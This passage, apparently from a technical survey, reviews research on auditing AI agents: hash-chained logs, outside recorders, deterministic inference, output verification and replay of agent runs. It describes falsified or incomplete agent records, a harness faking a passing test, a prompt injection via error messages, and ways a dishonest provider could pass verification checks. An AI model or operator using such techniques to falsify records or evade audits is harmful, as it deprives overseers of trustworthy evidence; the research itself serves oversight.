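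Chains also complicate deletion. When the shop deletes records past their retention period, it has to keep enough of the old hashes to connect the remaining records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says companies can instead accept a date before which nobody can check whether the set of records is intact.

### Unaltered, complete and true

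People who call a log "tamper-proof" often fail to distinguish between integrity, completeness and truth. Integrity means nobody changed a record after the recorder wrote it. Completeness means every relevant action has a record. Truth means the record was accurate when it was written. A hash chain can protect a false record, for example if a faulty tool sends the database a limit of 4,000 but the harness logs 400.

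| Fault | Hash chain alone | Chain with an outside anchor | Comparison with an outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record edited, later hashes replaced | Missed | Caught, if the anchor came before the edit | Caught, if the outside record has the same detail |
| Newest records cut off | Missed | Caught, if the anchor covers them | Caught |
| Action never recorded | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the action passed the outside recorder |
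| Record false when written | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the outside record has the same detail |

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that the third row follows from logic and that better cryptography can't change it. The proof assumes that the company's own team writes and signs the agent's log and may leave actions out. For example, the agent might have sent only two approved emails in March, or it might also have sent a third without approval, which the team left out of the log. The signed log and its anchor are identical in both cases. Any rule based only on this log must therefore return the same verdict in both, so it can never safely conclude that every email had approval.

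One email in the mail gateway's log is enough to disprove the claim if it is tied to the agent and has no matching entry in a complete list of approvals.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Zhao's theoretical argument on real software. The researchers added a hash chain to the records kept by aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model never produced.

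Records can be incomplete without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the whole reply, asks again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent as released, and in 19 of 28 runs the records lacked calls that the model had made, for this reason or a similar one. An auditor checking how the agent behaved after a rejection would find nothing in these records. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

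Careful reading is also an unreliable way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three models whether the records had been altered. The model that best distinguished altered records from originals flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by a majority of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The alterations were deliberately subtle, and a clumsy one would be easier to spot. Still, an auditor who finds nothing odd in a transcript has learned very little about whether it is complete.

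### Recorders outside the agent's reach

The remedy in both papers is a second record that the agent and its harness cannot write to. A harness has to contact the model to get an answer and has to act on other systems to change anything, so Dai and colleagues placed recorders at those two points. One logged all traffic with the model, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. A script then compared this outside log with the harness's own record. Items found only in the outside log were omissions, and items found only in the harness's record were inventions or alterations.

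The comparison caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had passed. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules before the runs, and the script found 64 of 66 alterations. The only unaltered records it flagged were 15 from SWE-agent that were in fact missing calls. These are strong results, but they took preparation. In an earlier round, with only the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, the script flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless quirk in how harnesses save a final result. After the researchers added more exceptions, it flagged one. A company would probably need to make similar adjustments for its own harness, and each exception could let a false record pass.

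The two recorders also catch different faults. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the false line appeared in the model traffic too. The log of programs still contained the test's failure code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. For the same reason, the shop's auditors need the cloud provider's log, the database's log, and a copy of what the model read and wrote.

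At the shop, the auditor would get the provider's log directly from the provider and match every database change to a call in a transcript, and every call to a change. How much this matching can establish depends on the agent's credentials. In a constructed example from Zhao, an agent's signed log contains three emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. Nobody can tell whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. A key issued to a single run, like the shop's K-590, would show whether the agent sent it.

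Sequence numbers help where no second log exists. If a gateway numbers every request as it passes and the log jumps from 5,116 to 5,118, the auditor knows a record is missing. The numbers have to come from the gateway, since a harness that skips logging an action can give that action's number to the next one. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating systems of several agents, puts separate recorders that number their records at five points, including model calls, tool calls and writes to memory. It acknowledges that this reveals gaps only on the routes the recorders cover.

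In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a command issues a signed receipt. A receipt is good evidence that an action happened, but the absence of receipts doesn't show that the agent did nothing, because it might have used a service that doesn't issue them.

Even a complete list of tool calls can omit the cause of a mistake. Suppose the engineer tells the agent to leave the payments database alone, and an hour later the harness shortens the conversation to save space and drops that instruction. If the next tool call changes the database, it looks like disobedience, although the instruction was missing from the model's latest input. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore record eight kinds of transfer inside and around the harness, such as shortening the conversation, writing to long-term memory, handing work to another agent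 and undoing earlier steps.

They tested this on 240 scripted runs, half of which had a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone revealed 20 of the 120 faults, while their full records revealed 118, with no false alarms. The comparison favors their design because they planted the kinds of fault that its fields are meant to catch. But it does show that a log can include every tool call and still not explain why the agent made them.

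### When the log is already gone

If nobody kept a log, an auditor may have only the text that the agents produced. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) make each agent's model slightly favor certain words, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports that the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly in tests with four to six agents.

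Finding the agent responsible for a failure was much harder. After the researchers removed all the names from the transcripts, they could identify the right agent in only about 22% to 24% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That is still far too unreliable for assigning blame. The method also requires every agent to cooperate beforehand, and it identifies who wrote a piece of text, so the shop couldn't use it to find out which command reached the database. It is of almost no use for auditing a single agent with administrator rights.

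### Speed and storage

Slowness is a weak reason for companies to reject good logging. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Some of the extra space holds separate fields, which make records easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. They planted the event and chose the search terms themselves, so an experienced investigator would probably do better with the plain log than this result suggests.

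The 8.3 milliseconds in *Auditable Agents* covers much more work. It is the median delay from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, scans it, applies the company's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Nian and colleagues timed 1,000 calls and measured 23.1 milliseconds for the slowest 1%. At 720 calls an hour, the median delay adds up to about six seconds. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

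Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run of 1,000 transfers, at 512 bytes each, needs about half a megabyte of storage. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. The records in their prototype averaged 524 bytes, close to the estimated 512. These figures exclude the text that the hashes refer to, and agents that work from screenshots need hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for every thousand transfers.

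### From the laboratory to a company

None of these measurements comes from a company's live systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated most of their events with a program on one computer, and their real agent traces contained only 38 events in total. Speed tests also don't show what happens when the recorder fails. If it failed while the checkout was down, the shop would have to choose between stopping the agent and letting it work without a record. Agent Flight Recorder continues without new anchors when the blockchain is unavailable, which lengthens the period whose records an intruder could rewrite.

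Laboratory tests also simplify the question of whether an agent can bypass the recorder. In the test whose rules Dai and colleagues fixed beforehand, each run had only one route to the outside network, and it went through their recorder. A company that has rented servers for ten years may have old keys, emergency accounts and scripts that nobody remembers. A prototype can't reveal how many of these the company's operations agent could use, so the company has to examine its own permissions and network to find out. Agent Flight Recorder excludes completeness from its goals for this reason. Shah and Kathrotia exclude an operator who can rewrite the store, though in a company somebody usually can.

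The 617 security findings in *Auditable Agents* come from an automated scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, so they don't measure how good anyone's logs are. Of these findings, 64% concern tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scanner rated 269 as critical but put only 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. Nian and colleagues treat insecure code as a sign that trustworthy records are unlikely, which is plausible but indirect. They acknowledge that they built all three tools behind their evidence, examined no commercial systems and never carried out a complete audit.

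Zhao describes a more convincing test that wasn't run for the paper. Testers would plant known violations, keep a complete reference copy of the records, then delete fields or whole entries and sign the shortened log again. They would count how often the auditor found the violation, wrongly accused the agent, or correctly said that the evidence was insufficient. The shop could run this test in a copy of its own systems, with its own credentials and auditors, and would learn more from it than from any published detection rate.

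## Experiments on getting the same output from a model twice

If nobody kept an outside record to check the transcript against, an auditor might give the model the recorded input again and see whether it returns the recorded output. A mismatch alone would not prove the transcript false, because the model can answer the same input differently each time, so the auditor first has to know how much its answers normally vary.

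### How a model picks the next token

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it turns the scores into probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the usual formula:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)`

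Here `z_i` is the score of token i and T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across the tokens. Suppose the shop's agent is about to write a new connection limit, and the model gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to the tokens 400, 800 and 600. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%.

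The software then chooses a token, often by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and taking the first token at which the running total of the probabilities exceeds that number. If the draw is 0.70, the agent writes 800 at a temperature of 1 but 400 at a temperature of 0.5. A program calculates the draws from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same draws. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score, a method engineers call greedy decoding.

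Either a fixed seed or a temperature of zero would make the model repeat its output if the token scores were identical on every run, but they vary slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, that variation can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can differ too.

### Why the scores vary

Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

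Real hardware usually keeps more digits, but a model's scores come from very long sums. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results, although the true total is always zero.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the parallel design of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, mostly doesn't explain why a model gives different outputs for the same input. Many engineers think it does, because a GPU's many cores can finish in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives identical bits every time, and the calculation behind each token normally has no step that depends on which core finishes first.

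The order of addition depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. In a large batch, each core can take one request and add its numbers from left to right, which gives 1,000 in the example above. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel, the routine that does the arithmetic, may split each sum across several cores. One core then holds the 1,000 while another adds the two 4s, and the total is 1,010. On a shared service, the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. The shop can't see the batch size, and its harness can't record it.

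*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study, found that the number and version of the GPUs can also change a model's responses significantly. The effect was strongest in models that write out long reasoning, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

### Making a server repeat itself

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which Feynman's birthplace was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. That difference is harmless, but the same variation could do harm if an agent were setting a connection limit and two values were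 almost equally likely.

The fix was to write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations needed the change, and afterwards all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the ordinary software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the ordinary software.

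The same month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, added a repeatable mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests on Qwen3-8B with 50 trials each. Ordinary mode produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in one test, while the repeatable mode produced only one in every test. The repeatable mode also accepts a seed with each request, which makes outputs repeatable at temperatures above zero.

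The average slowdown was 34% with two of the three attention kernels that LMSYS tried, and between 45% and 55% with the third. At that time the mode did not support models spread over more than two GPUs. It also did not support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Many large models use this design. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) reports that two later methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, address the same causes with verification and padding.

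A company that runs its own model could probably accept an agent that takes a third longer to answer. A provider that serves thousands of customers would need roughly a third more hardware to handle the same traffic, so it has good reason to leave deterministic mode off unless customers pay for it.

### Identical bits on different machines

The batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on fixed hardware and software. An auditor rarely has the same GPU as the provider, so some researchers avoid the rounding problem by using integers, which add up to the same total in any order as long as the total fits in the space available. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical bits on a CPU and a GPU, and identical scores on two processor families. In its smaller tests of fidelity, the top token matched the reference at 509 of 512 positions.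 The reported speed gains are relative to the engine's own slow baseline, so they give little indication of how its speed compares with ordinary serving.

*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) combines integers with scaling factors that are powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two normally changes a number's exponent but not its digits, so it causes no rounding, and different kernels must produce identical results, bit for bit. This guarantee fails for numbers that are too large or extremely small.

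A simpler approach is to run one request at a time on one machine. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observed that a local model with a fixed seed repeats its output exactly under these conditions, but did not report the number of trials. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), however, only 16 of 20 repetitions of a fixed model on a fixed input on a GPU matched the first output token for token. An auditor should therefore measure how reliably a particular installation repeats its own output before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

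### Checking an output by regenerating it

If exact repetition isn't available, an auditor can still check whether the recorded output is close enough to what the model would have produced. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for customers who want to know whether a provider runs the model it advertises. The provider generates text with a known seed. A verifier then feeds the prompt and the whole output into a trusted copy of the model at once, and calculates which token the same seed would have selected at each position. Each calculation uses the provider's own text up to that point, so an early mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished text this way is three to five times as fast as generating it.

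The researchers tested three open-weight models, meaning models whose developers have published the weights, on 2,000 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. The verifier used an H200 GPU and the serving program vLLM. These are the shares of tokens that matched, rounded to whole percentages:

| How the provider ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified, on an H200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
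| As specified, on an older A100 | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| As specified, with different serving software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Stored intermediate results at lower precision | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of the tokens matched, because at most positions in a text one token is much more likely than the others. A match rate of 80% in this experiment would therefore mean that something was wrong. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest provider with different software also matched less often (95%) than one that saved memory by storing intermediate results at lower precision (96%). This is a mixture-of-experts model, and the part of the network that handles a token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

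Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far each recorded token's score, after the seeded random adjustment, falls below that of the token the verifier would have picked. The gap is small for a near-tie and large for a token the model would hardly ever choose. Averaged over about 300 tokens, the gaps distinguished 4-bit weights from honest runs almost perfectly. Detecting the lower-precision storage took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

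The method was less reliable when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware as honest. In that case, the standard score could not detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens. The change was detectable when the provider and verifier used the same setup. Runs with different serving software differed so much that the researchers left them out of the main results for this model. They let users decide whether such differences are acceptable.

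The main difficulty for an auditor investigating one database change is having too few tokens. The call that set the limit to 400 may be only 50 tokens long, and at the usual sample sizes the method tests a whole batch of text rather than each answer in it. The shop could get good evidence that its provider ran the promised model that evening, but much weaker evidence that this particular call is genuine. An invented sentence might still stand out if the model would almost never have written it. However, the experiments tested wrong configurations and faulty sampling, not edited transcripts.

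A second method from the same paper needs far less text. The provider saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values as the model runs, and the verifier compares it with a recalculated one. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the fingerprint shows only that the text and the internal values are consistent with each other, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and obtain a valid fingerprint.

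In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues also tried the first method on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero. Groq's output was close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's was consistent with the lower precision it advertised. Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template, the standard text a service wraps around each conversation, which probably explains much of their difference. A mismatch shows that the provider's setup differs from the verifier's, but an auditor needs more evidence to decide whether that is a fault. A dishonest provider could pass spot checks like these by running the proper model only for requests at a temperature of zero.

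### What an auditor can obtain

To regenerate an output, the auditor needs the exact input, the weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the seed. For an identical result, the auditor usually also needs the same kernels, hardware and batch size, or a serving mode that removes their influence. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that outputs diverged between numerical precisions at a temperature of zero, even with the software's repeatability settings on. The operating system can also matter. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites a notice from the software company Red Hat that a standard mathematical function gives slightly different results in different versions of a system library.

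How much of this the auditor can get depends mainly on who runs the model and whether its weights are public.

| Needed for regeneration | Company runs an open-weight model | Provider runs an open-weight model | Provider runs a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Yes, if logged | Harness's copy, but the provider may add a template | Harness's copy, but the provider may add text |
| Weights | Yes | Public copy | No, at best a version name |
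| Numerical precision | Yes | As advertised; spot checks can test it | Only if the provider discloses it |
| Kernels, software and hardware | Yes, if logged | Only if the provider discloses them | Only if the provider discloses them |
| Batch size | Yes, if logged | No, in most cases | No, in most cases |
| Sampling settings | Yes, if logged | As sent | As sent, if the provider accepts them |
| Seed | Yes, if logged | Only if the provider accepts one and its sampling method is known | Only if the provider accepts one |

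The last column is the weakest, and a company that wants one of the strongest models will probably be in it. Shah notes that some of these models may not accept a temperature setting. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that customers can't use either of their methods on a closed model, although the provider can use both on its own traffic. So the shop's auditor would have to rely on the provider's word or on a reviewer with access to the weights.

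Some models reproduce their outputs much more consistently than others. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, made 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread in consistency. A tolerance for differences between outputs that suits one model could therefore cause constant false alarms with another. Zhou also proves that if nobody can verify one agent's output in a chain, the outputs of all later agents become unverifiable too.

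In theory, a cryptographic proof could solve the problem of closed weights, because it lets an outsider check a calculation without seeing the model. *Seal, Then Sample* did this for Llama-2-70B, and checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the output and its proof took almost 14 hours, and the proof covered only five of the calculation's 163 sections. Running the wrong model would probably affect nearly every section, but if a provider altered only one, five sections picked at random would include it about 3% of the time. No company could run an operations agent at this speed, though an auditor might one day request such a proof for a single disputed output.

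If the auditor gets everything in the table and the model's output again matches the recorded call for 400 connections, bit for bit, the match shows only that this model produces that call from the recorded input. A company could invent an input and run the model on it to get a genuine output, so the match doesn't show that the model received the recorded input that evening. If somebody had planted an instruction in the error messages, regeneration would reproduce the resulting harmful call just as exactly. The match also doesn't show whether engineer E-22 approved the change or whether the database had enough memory for it.

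Mandl and colleagues argue against requiring identical output when controlling a process. They would let the model's runs vary, but fix in advance the check that each result must pass before it takes effect. At the shop, one run might propose 380 connections and another 400, and both would be acceptable if they passed the approval check. The auditor can test that check without the provider's weights or seed.

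## Experiments on replaying a whole agent run

One run of the shop's operations agent can contain dozens of outputs like the call for 400 connections, and between outputs the agent reads and changes systems that other people also use. Even if an auditor could regenerate every output, that would not restore the database to its state at 21:14. Researchers have tried other ways to reproduce a whole run, but they use the same words for three different activities.

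### Three meanings of reproducibility

In a reconstruction, the auditor works out what happened from the records, without running anything again. In a replay, the auditor reruns the harness with the recorded model and tool responses in place of live ones. In a fresh run, the auditor gives the live agent the same task again, preferably in a test copy of the system. For the evening of the slow checkout, the auditor can use reconstruction to establish who approved the limit of 400, replay to establish whether the harness would hold the same call again, and a series of fresh runs to see how often the agent starts by asking for 800.

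An auditor can't rely on the labels that products and papers use to know which of these they are getting. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) uses "replay" for fresh runs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has five replay modes, three of which don't run anything. Its "exact" mode reports only whether the original run had a fixed software environment and a seed on every model call. An auditor told that a company's agent is "exactly replayable" should ask what runs again and what comes from storage.

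### How record-and-replay works

A program normally repeats itself exactly if it receives the same inputs, so a recorder only has to save the inputs that could be different next time. *agentrr*, a debugging tool still in pre-release, saves four kinds: model calls, tool calls, clock readings and random numbers. At the shop, a replay would go like this:

1. During the original run, the recorder saves each of these values with the request that produced it.
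2. Later, the auditor starts the same version of the harness on a machine with no network access.
3. The harness sends its first request to the model. The recorder intercepts it and returns the response from that evening.
4. When the recorded response asks for 800 connections, the harness applies its policy again and holds the call. The recorder returns engineer E-22's refusal.
5. The recorder compares each new request with the original one and stops at the first mismatch.

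If the harness allowed the call for 800 this time, the auditor would know from the mismatch that the policy or the harness had changed, or that the transcript was wrong. The rest of the replay would be hard to interpret, because the remaining recorded responses belong to requests the program is no longer making.

Replay tools differ in how they match a request to its recorded response. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which looks up each response by a hash of the request. This needs an extra rule if the agent sends the same request twice and gets different answers, as it might when it checks the database load before and after a change. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses order instead, so the third call to a tool gets that tool's third recorded response. The system detects a change in the number of calls, but not a change in the order of calls to different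 tools. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) requires both the position and the content of a request to match, which is the safest of the three rules for an audit.

Nakajima also distinguishes strict from permissive replay. A strict replay stops with an error at the first event that differs from the log. A permissive replay uses the recorded result wherever an event matches and calls the model again where it doesn't. If the harness reads the computer's clock instead of the recorded time, a strict replay would stop and identify the event, but a permissive one would still finish. An auditor should therefore give no weight to the mere fact that a permissive replay finished.

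The choice matters most when somebody has changed the agent. If new instructions lead it to ask for the database's memory use, which the old agent never checked, the recording contains no response to replay. The replay can stop, make a live call, or send the request to a test copy of the database. For an agent with administrator rights, a live call is the worst option, because a replay meant as a test could then change a working system. Khatchadourian recommends choosing a rule for such cases in advance. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* advises users to delete the recording and make a new one when an agent's instructions change significantly.

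*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon a recording stops being useful after a change of model. In about 900 runs, Gonuguntla restarted coding agents partway through their tasks and let either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over early, its first command differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% for the same model. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded states after that point were still valid. She also used old recordings to predict whether each switch would solve the task. Success was either predicted or achieved in only five cases, and the prediction was wrong in all five. That sample is small because both models were small and solved very few tasks, but the early divergence is convincing enough that an auditor can't use a recording of an old model to find out how its replacement would have behaved.

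### How faithful the replays were

*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays of five workloads. The tool, agrepl, sits between the agent and the network, records all the traffic, and later serves it back with outside connections blocked. Median time per step fell by 98.3%, mostly because replay doesn't wait for a model. The project page, Taiwrash's *agrepl*, describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", although the agent's program runs again. Perfect fidelity is roughly what this design should produce, and it doesn't show that the model would give the same answers twice.

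Nakajima's demonstration has the same limit, because all the responses came from stored files. An agent that researches three invented companies produced a log of 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and a second run reproduced the log byte for byte. Replay also requires the program to follow rules, such as taking the time from the recorded event and new identifiers from a repeatable generator. Nothing enforces these rules while the agent runs, so a violation only becomes visible at the first strict replay.

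Replays of older recordings have been less successful. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took all 71 failed runs from an archive of a GPT-4o agent working in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, mail, music and payment apps. They ran the agent's recorded code again twice, without the model, and compared the printed text, database changes and test results with the originals. Under the archive's declared settings, 42 runs matched both times. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched both times.

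Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 runs that failed the comparison under the declared settings, the text of a login token's expiry differed. Liu and Lu let these runs continue to the end, and 24 reached the same database state and test result as the original, so an auditor who compared only the text would have rejected 24 good replays. The last one never finished. In the other four runs, the printed text and test results matched but the database contents did not, so an auditor who compared only the test results would have accepted bad replays.

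Even a replay that passed every check could differ in a way that mattered later. In one case, two replays of the same run had identical printed text, database rows and test results. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in each replay. It logged out, then sent one read request and one write request with an earlier login token. In one replay, the logout cancelled that token, so both requests failed. In the other, it cancelled a different token, so both succeeded and the write added a row to the playlist data. With an administrator's credentials, the same hidden difference would determine whether a cancelled key still worked.

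Comparing replays with each other doesn't solve this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't saved the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, every state matched. The final score never differed in any version of the test, so checking only the outcome would have missed the fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a restored run to publish a measured rate of agreement with the original.

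### Changing one part of a recorded run

A replay becomes more useful when the auditor deliberately changes something. Chawla and Koul's version, called cut-point replay, takes some responses from the recording and runs other parts live with new code. A company can use it to test whether its fix would have stopped a past incident.

Chronicle includes six recorded failures, among them a refund to the wrong amount, an email to too many people and a deleted production file. In one, someone asks for a trade worth about $1,000 and the tool reads the amount as a number of shares, so it sells about $190,000 of stock. The test replays the model's recorded request and runs the trading tool live. The old tool repeats the sale, and a tool with a limit refuses it. In all six incidents, the test failed the old code and passed both the fix and a harmless edit. A simpler test that took every response from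 the recording failed all three versions because it never ran the tool.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, such as changing "greater than" to "less than". The cut-point tests caught 51, and the simpler test caught none. No test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the others, because the recorded input never exposed the difference. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored. The cut-point tests caught every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through, but they might miss one that lets through a different unsafe action, because each recording contains only one input.

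Recording added a median of 23 microseconds to each model or tool call, and the replays were identical in 20 repetitions. However, all six agents used simulated models and had only three steps, and the same people wrote the agents, the fixes and the tests. The experiment shows that the mechanism works and adds almost no delay, but it is still unknown how often it would help with a long incident in a real company.

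Counterfactual replay is meant to find the cause of a failure. Suppose an instruction planted in an error message leads the shop's agent to ask for 4,000 connections. The tool call did the damage, but the choice that led to it may have come two steps earlier. Shah's Causal Agent Replay keeps everything before a chosen step as recorded, has the model redo that step, and runs the agent forward many times. If the failure often disappears, the choice at that step mattered.

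Running forward also resamples all the later steps, so an irrelevant early step can look important simply because the decisive step comes after it. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference. *ReplayRCA* (2026) deals with a similar problem by comparing each changed action with a placebo at the same step.

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah built an artificial example of this kind. Changing either step prevented the failure, so testing them separately would give each the full blame. His method instead averages a step's effect over different combinations of the other steps. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two faulty steps and almost nothing to a third, and the total was very close to the correct 0.91. These are good results, but he validated the method only on artificial models with known answers. The system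 can also report how often a replayed model chooses the recorded action again, but Shah gives no figure for this action-match rate. Without one, an auditor can't tell how much of a changed outcome comes from imperfect replay.

### Running the agent afresh

Even a small chance of a mismatch at each step makes a long run hard to reproduce exactly. If each step of a fresh 100-step run matches the original with probability 0.99, the whole run matches with probability `0.99^100`, or about 37%. At 0.999 per step the figure is about 90%, and at 0.95 it is below 1%.

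This calculation is exact only if 0.99 is the chance that a step matches when all the earlier steps have matched. A match rate averaged over whole runs is a different quantity, because steps are not independent. Once the agent issues a different command, it reads a different result, and the next step is more likely to differ too. An average match of 99% over 100 steps means an average of one mismatch per run. Every run could have exactly one mismatch, so that none matches completely, or 99 runs in 100 could match completely while the other differs at every step.

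In Gonuguntla's runs with an unchanged model, when one of the models continued from an early restart, its first command differed from the original 35% of the time. If every command had carried the same risk, runs would have diverged after about two matching commands on average. The runs that diverged did so after about five, so the risk of divergence must have varied between steps or between tasks.

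Other studies also found that runs tend to diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on the same 500 tasks, with three models and two harnesses. Runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their text. The share of tasks an agent solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repetitions, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove this variation. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical agents, the median point of divergence was the first action in three of the four test conditions.

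Repeated runs of an agent can reach the same decision through different actions. Khatchadourian analyzed 2,957 runs of agents on invented compliance and data-repair cases. On the data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, it decided all three times to quarantine a record with a negative price, but called the tool for alerting a human only in the first run. A company that compared only the decisions would miss this difference.

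The 84% may be too high, because the test program recorded "quarantine" by default when it couldn't read a decision, and the logs don't show where this happened. The program also rewrote the logs of cases with changing decisions and left the tool outputs blank, so the records are least complete for the cases that an auditor would want to investigate. Consistency rates from three runs and eight runs are also not comparable. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the probability that all runs agree is 73% for three runs but only 43% for eight.

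*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports more reassuring results from 1,140 runs of six models. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of the calls, and this variation was not significantly related to success. I would not extend that finding to privileged agents, because a detail of a call can be the difference between 400 connections and 4,000. Runs can also differ in whether an action is completed. In three groups of clinical runs in *Same Patient, Different Order*, the agent placed a referral in four out of five runs and failed to place it in the other because its request was malformed.

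### Whether an auditor has to run the agent again

Some researchers think a faithful recording is enough. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may execute, records enough information to repeat each authorization decision later without running the model or touching any outside system. It argues that the model's reasoning is unstable, but that an ordinary rule can decide whether to allow an action and give the same answer every time. Mandl and colleagues likewise hold that a company can trace, without rerunning the model, how a result came about and why it was accepted.

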